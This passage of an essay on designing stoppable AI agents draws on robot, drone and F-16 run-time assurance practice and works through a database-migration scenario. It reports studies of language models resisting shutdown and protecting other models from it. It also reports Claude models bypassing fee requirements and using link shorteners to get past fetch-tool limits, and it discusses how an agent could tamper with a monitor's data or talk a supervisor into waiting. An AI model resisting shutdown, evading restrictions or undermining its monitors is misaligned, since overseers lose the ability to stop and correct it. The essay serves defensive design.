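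Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but would have no preference between a long run and a short one. It would then have no reason to give anything up to get a longer run by preventing a shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents this way by reducing their reward when they keep choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, the agents learned to vary the length of their runs almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

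Thorstad argues that this method reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but an agent trained by this method presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. The loss may be worth accepting if resistance to shutdown is likely and dangerous, but not for a machine with a reliable off switch that it can't reach.

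Batteries complicate Thornley's proposal in two ways. If an empty battery ends a drone's run, a drone with no preference about the length of its run has no reason to save power or go home in time to recharge, so a fixed low-battery rule would have to make it do so. If the drone goes home, recharges and flies again, its run has not ended. Coming back when called and finishing the search first are then two runs of the same length, and the proposal allows the drone to prefer finishing the search.

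## What robot practice offers designers of software agents

Besides getting an agent's incentives right, somebody has to build the means of stopping it. AI researchers, developers and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and that July they published a consensus with ten principles for managing the risks of software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. One of the principles, interruptibility, is that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

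Developers should build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, as a privileged function of the system the agent runs on. They should let people redirect an agent without ending the whole job, and escalate from slowing or pausing it to isolating it and finally shutting it down. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary, whereas a robot's stop button only has to prevent further harm.

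### Where robot practice is more specific

A robot's stop works best when it removes something the robot needs and can't supply for itself, such as power. The equivalents for a software agent are its network connection, the computer it runs on, and the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Revoking a database password keeps an agent from changing the database whether or not it reads a message telling it to stop. At Goodwood, though, the kill switch was in the same box as the flight controller, and an agent can have a similar hidden connection to its stop mechanism. An agent with administrator rights over the cloud account that hosts the mechanism could accidentally delete the mechanism while clearing out unused programs. Designers can look for such connections by listing everything the agent has permission to change.

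The Singapore guidance matches interventions to the seriousness of the problem. Drone designers also consider which functions still work, so a drone that can't navigate home lands instead. An agent that loses its connection to the backups can't restore them, so a plan that relies on restoring a backup needs a simpler fallback, such as blocking all further changes.

Slowing an agent down is useful because people take time to react. If an agent wrongly deletes 50 records a second and its operator needs 40 seconds to notice and stop it, 2,000 records are lost. At one record a second, the loss is 40. Similarly, a warehouse truck travels farther before stopping when it is moving faster. A designer can set an agent's speed limit according to how much damage people could repair.

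A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. A robot that stops when its heartbeat signal disappears doesn't need a command, and software can copy this with permissions that expire. Suppose an agent's credentials last five minutes and its supervisor renews them every minute. The agent can keep working through four missed renewals in a row, but if the supervisor crashes, the agent loses access within five minutes whether or not it cooperates. The drawback, as with a light show's shared base station, is that one failure can affect every agent. If 1,000 agents depend on one supervisor, a crash interrupts them all at about the same time, so the fallback has to be safe when they all use it at once.

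Tests of the stop mechanism should include moments when stopping is awkward. The drone that Chambers and colleagues tested switched to manual control when asked in mid-flight, but not when asked in the first second of take-off. For an agent, such moments include starting up, writing a file and handing work to another agent. Stopping a 40-step job before, during and after each step, with five kinds of interruption, takes 600 runs. A company can do all 600 overnight on copies of its systems, while a drone team risks a drone on each run. But the company has to seal off the copies properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found configuration faults in its own test environments that its Claude models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

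An agent's message that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has, as PX4's pause fault showed. If the agent was changing a database, the database's log is better evidence, because it records whether changes are still arriving. An agent can also start other agents or schedule jobs to run later, and the stop is complete only when these have ended or been cancelled too.

The Singapore guidance on interruptibility has no rule about who may restart a stopped agent, a question that factory standards treat with great care. Many servers run a program that restarts any other program that quits, so that a website can recover from a crash without human help. If an operator shuts down an agent but leaves that program running, it may restart the agent within seconds. Yarbo's mower software restored deleted files in much the same way. A stop ordered by a person should therefore stay in effect until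 a person releases it, as it does under ISO 13850. An agent that paused because another service was busy can reasonably resume by itself once it has checked that the service is free.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called to him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex controller and a simpler backup takes over when safety requires it. The complex controller can be a person, as in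 the F-16, or a program that engineers can't fully verify.

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in engineering, describes how a decision module switches from the complex controller to a verified safety controller when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The main controller is highly optimised, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers the use of run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of complex functions in aircraft.

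The decision module has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid it. The same formula gives a vehicle's stopping distance and a geofence's margin.

Complicated systems may have no practical formula of this kind, so the module relies on prediction instead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the safety controller then took over. The complex controller keeps control only if the predicted outcome is safe. Under the equivalent rule for software, an agent may take its next step only if the fallback would still work afterwards. It could delete a customer's record while a backup exists, but not after deleting the backup.

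Run-time assurance appeals to AI developers because they can base the safety argument on the monitor and the backup, and retrain or replace the AI without redoing that argument. The conditions for this may be stricter than they look. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. The guarantee also fails if the monitor or the backup runs incorrectly. Hobbs and colleagues don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

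The designers of the F-16 system ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not act during a landing or in-flight refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

People who run software agents would probably also switch off a monitor that kept blocking harmless work. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of actions and a job takes 500 actions, fewer than one job in 100 will finish without a false block. For 95% of jobs to do so, it could wrongly block only about one action in 10,000. An F-16 pilot can switch off the monitor that checks the pilot's own flying. The people in charge of a software agent need that switch too, but the agent must not have it.

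A software version would need a definition of unsafe states that a program can check, and a way to observe the system's state without relying on the agent's description of it. It would also need control over every route by which the agent can act, and a fallback that works from every state the monitor allows. A terrain map largely defines what is unsafe for an F-16, but nobody has a comparable map of everything an office agent could get wrong. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these methods to language-model agents an open question. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of protection can be enough, because designers can't list an agent's possible failures in advance. It cites attacks that succeeded more than 84% of the time on a security benchmark for agents.

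Existing designs solve parts of this. In *GURU*, a rules engine stands between the learned agents and validated programs, such as one that steers aircraft away from each other. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks the changes an agent proposes to cloud systems before they take effect, but the gate can give only a probability that a change is correct. Anthropic has a monitor that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is a good fallback in a test because nobody depends on the result.

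Outside tests, an agent's backup may have to be another AI, which nobody can verify in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding. The method could help with software agents, but only where a simple program can tell a safe plan from an unsafe one.

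### An agent halfway through moving a database

Suppose a company has an agent move a million customer records from an old database to a new one overnight, in batches of 1,000 that take ten seconds each. For each batch, the agent copies the records, checks the copies and then updates a directory that sends each customer to the right database. A supervisor program checks the agent's progress and passes on commands from the staff. Partway through batch 401, the agent stops receiving the supervisor's heartbeat signal. It can't tell whether the supervisor has crashed or somebody has cut the connection because the move is going wrong.

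| Response | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 400,000 customers in the new database, 600,000 in the old, and one unfinished batch | Stray or missing records, unless the database discards the unfinished batch |
| Finish the current batch | 401,000 customers in the new database and 599,000 in the old | Up to 1,000 more bad records if the move is faulty |
| Roll back everything | All customers in the old database after more than an hour | Loss of changes that customers have made since the move |
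| Carry on | All customers in the new database after another 100 minutes | Up to 600,000 more bad records, with nobody able to step in |

An agent can safely stop at once if someone has prepared for it. Databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If each batch is copied in one transaction, the database discards the copies from an unfinished batch by itself, even if the agent's computer has lost power. Without transactions, an abrupt stop during the directory update could leave some customers in a batch directed to the new database and others to the old one.

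If an agent loses contact with its supervisor, finishing the current batch is reasonable when stopping midway would leave the data inconsistent. The agent needs a time limit for this, because the fault that cut off the supervisor may also have frozen the database. In this example, the agent doesn't need to finish the batch, because database transactions can undo a partial one.

Rolling back means making 400,000 unsupervised changes to records that are working. If one in 1,000 of those customers has placed an order or changed an address since the move, restoring the old records would lose 400 updates. Like a drone's flight home, a rollback has hazards of its own, so normally only a person should order it.

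Carrying on might be right if the staff had approved it beforehand and a half-moved database were dangerous in itself. Here both databases work and a delay would do little harm. Training an agent to finish jobs could also bias it toward carrying on, so the staff should choose the response in advance instead of leaving it to the agent.

The agent should probably discard the unfinished batch, make no more changes and alert the staff by a route that doesn't depend on the supervisor. Its permission to change the databases should expire a few minutes later in any case. When the supervisor recovers, it may treat the agent as crashed and start a replacement, and two agents moving the same customers could overwrite each other's work. The supervisor can avoid this by waiting for the first agent's permission to expire before starting another.

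Like hovering, holding in this state is safe only for a while. If another team switches off the old database at 6 a.m. as planned, 600,000 customers will lose access to their records. The alert therefore has to include the deadline, and the other team's shutdown should wait for confirmation that the move is complete.

The agent's home point is the last complete state that the supervisor has checked, here the end of batch 400. It consists of the contents of both databases, a directory that matches them and a list of any jobs the agent has started elsewhere. It moves forward as the work proceeds. The company should store it where the agent can't alter it and practise returning to it before the job begins. A wrong home point causes no visible trouble until a machine tries to return to it, as happened with the helicopter lost at Ballina.

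Rolling back to the original database is a longer return home. If undoing a batch takes as long as moving it and the staff have three quiet hours for the work, an agent can work for 90 minutes before a full rollback no longer fits. This one stopped after about 67 minutes, and undoing its work would take as long again, so the staff have about 45 minutes to decide whether to roll back. A well-designed job would pause at the 90-minute mark and ask for approval to continue, because any further work would leave too little time for a full rollback.

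Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent emails each customer after moving their record, 400,000 people already have the message. The designer should put such steps at the end of the job and allow them only while the supervisor is in contact.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A database has states in which it can safely stop because its designers built transactions into it. An agent that has paid half of a company's suppliers, or is defending a network during a cyberattack, may do harm no matter when it stops. Robots that can sit on the floor make safe interruption look easier than it is for such agents.

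The backup controller of a fixed-wing aircraft can guide it into a circle that it can keep flying safely. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same idea for spacecraft, which can wait in a safe orbit. A network under attack could similarly fall back from its software agent to a simple program that keeps blocking known threats. But somebody has to build and test that program before the agent starts work. If nobody can, the agent probably shouldn't have the authority to act alone.

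An agent's effects can also reach further than a drone's. A falling drone can hit only what is beneath it, while an agent can affect systems its operator doesn't control. If it publishes a confidential file, others may copy the file within seconds, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The Singapore principle makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects, but that party can't delete copies from other people's computers. Delays and limits are often more useful than reversal. If outgoing emails are held for ten minutes, an operator who notices a mistake in that time can cancel them. A spending limit or a list of permitted websites works like a geofence and can likewise obstruct urgent work.

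Agents don't always respect such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models, some on websites run by US government agencies. Two of the four kinds of behaviour it lists involved getting around a restriction. Claude bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it had disclosed earlier. Still, an agent trained to solve problems may look for a way around a restriction, whereas a drone that reaches a geofence carries out a programmed response.

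An agent can also model its own stop mechanism, which a drone running fixed rules cannot. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, as Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), and so has one controlling a robot, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*

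Researchers disagree about why some models interfere with shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour in one test environment to ambiguous instructions, which told models both to finish a task and to accept shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, all three models tested complied every time. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, got the same result in 100 runs with one of those models. However, a model that interfered 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without interfering.

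Ambiguity may not explain every case. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered even when explicitly told not to. Dawn Song's team studied models that protected other models from shutdown. She said the team's prompts did not stress finishing a task, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

The ambiguity explanation is only mildly reassuring for a designer. Operators often write ambiguous instructions, so a stop command shouldn't depend on how carefully they worded the task. Google DeepMind's researchers themselves see the results as a sign that accidents could happen.

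### Whether an external stop is enough

If a stop mechanism is fully separate from the agent, it may not matter whether the agent accepts being stopped. Run-time assurance supports this view. Hobbs and colleagues define an assured mechanism as one that keeps the system safe whatever the main controller does. Engineers can also inspect and test a switch, but they have no comparable way to confirm how a large AI model will react to being stopped in a new situation. Retraining the model may also change its disposition toward being stopped without changing the switch.

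But the guarantee covers only what the engineers included in their description of the system. The F-16's flight controls can't edit the terrain map or persuade the pilot to turn the monitor off. A software agent with broad access might be able to change the data its monitor relies on, or give its supervisor a convincing reason to wait. An agent that resists being stopped is more likely to try these things, so its resistance also makes the external stop less reliable.

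A willing agent can also report the jobs it has started and hand over half-finished work in good order. It may stop when the external protections have already failed. In the earlier security incidents, a configuration error connected Claude models to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned, but in some cases the models tried to stop the task themselves.

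It is hard to know whether an agent has this disposition. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model might follow a clear instruction to accept shutdown and still reason that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goals. Adding an instruction for each unwanted behaviour would then work only until the model found an unwanted behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. Another commenter replied that following instructions and an ordinary wish to finish the task were enough to explain the results. Formal proposals for building in acceptance of shutdown do not rely on instructions, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for today's models.

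An external stop is probably enough for an agent with a narrow job, such as the database agent, provided that every change the agent makes passes through a gate and the database can discard unfinished work without the agent's help. The case for relying on an external stop alone is much weaker for an agent with broad permissions, and weakest for one that helps to write or run its own monitoring. Designers of those agents need both protections, and they should build the stop to work without the agent's cooperation.
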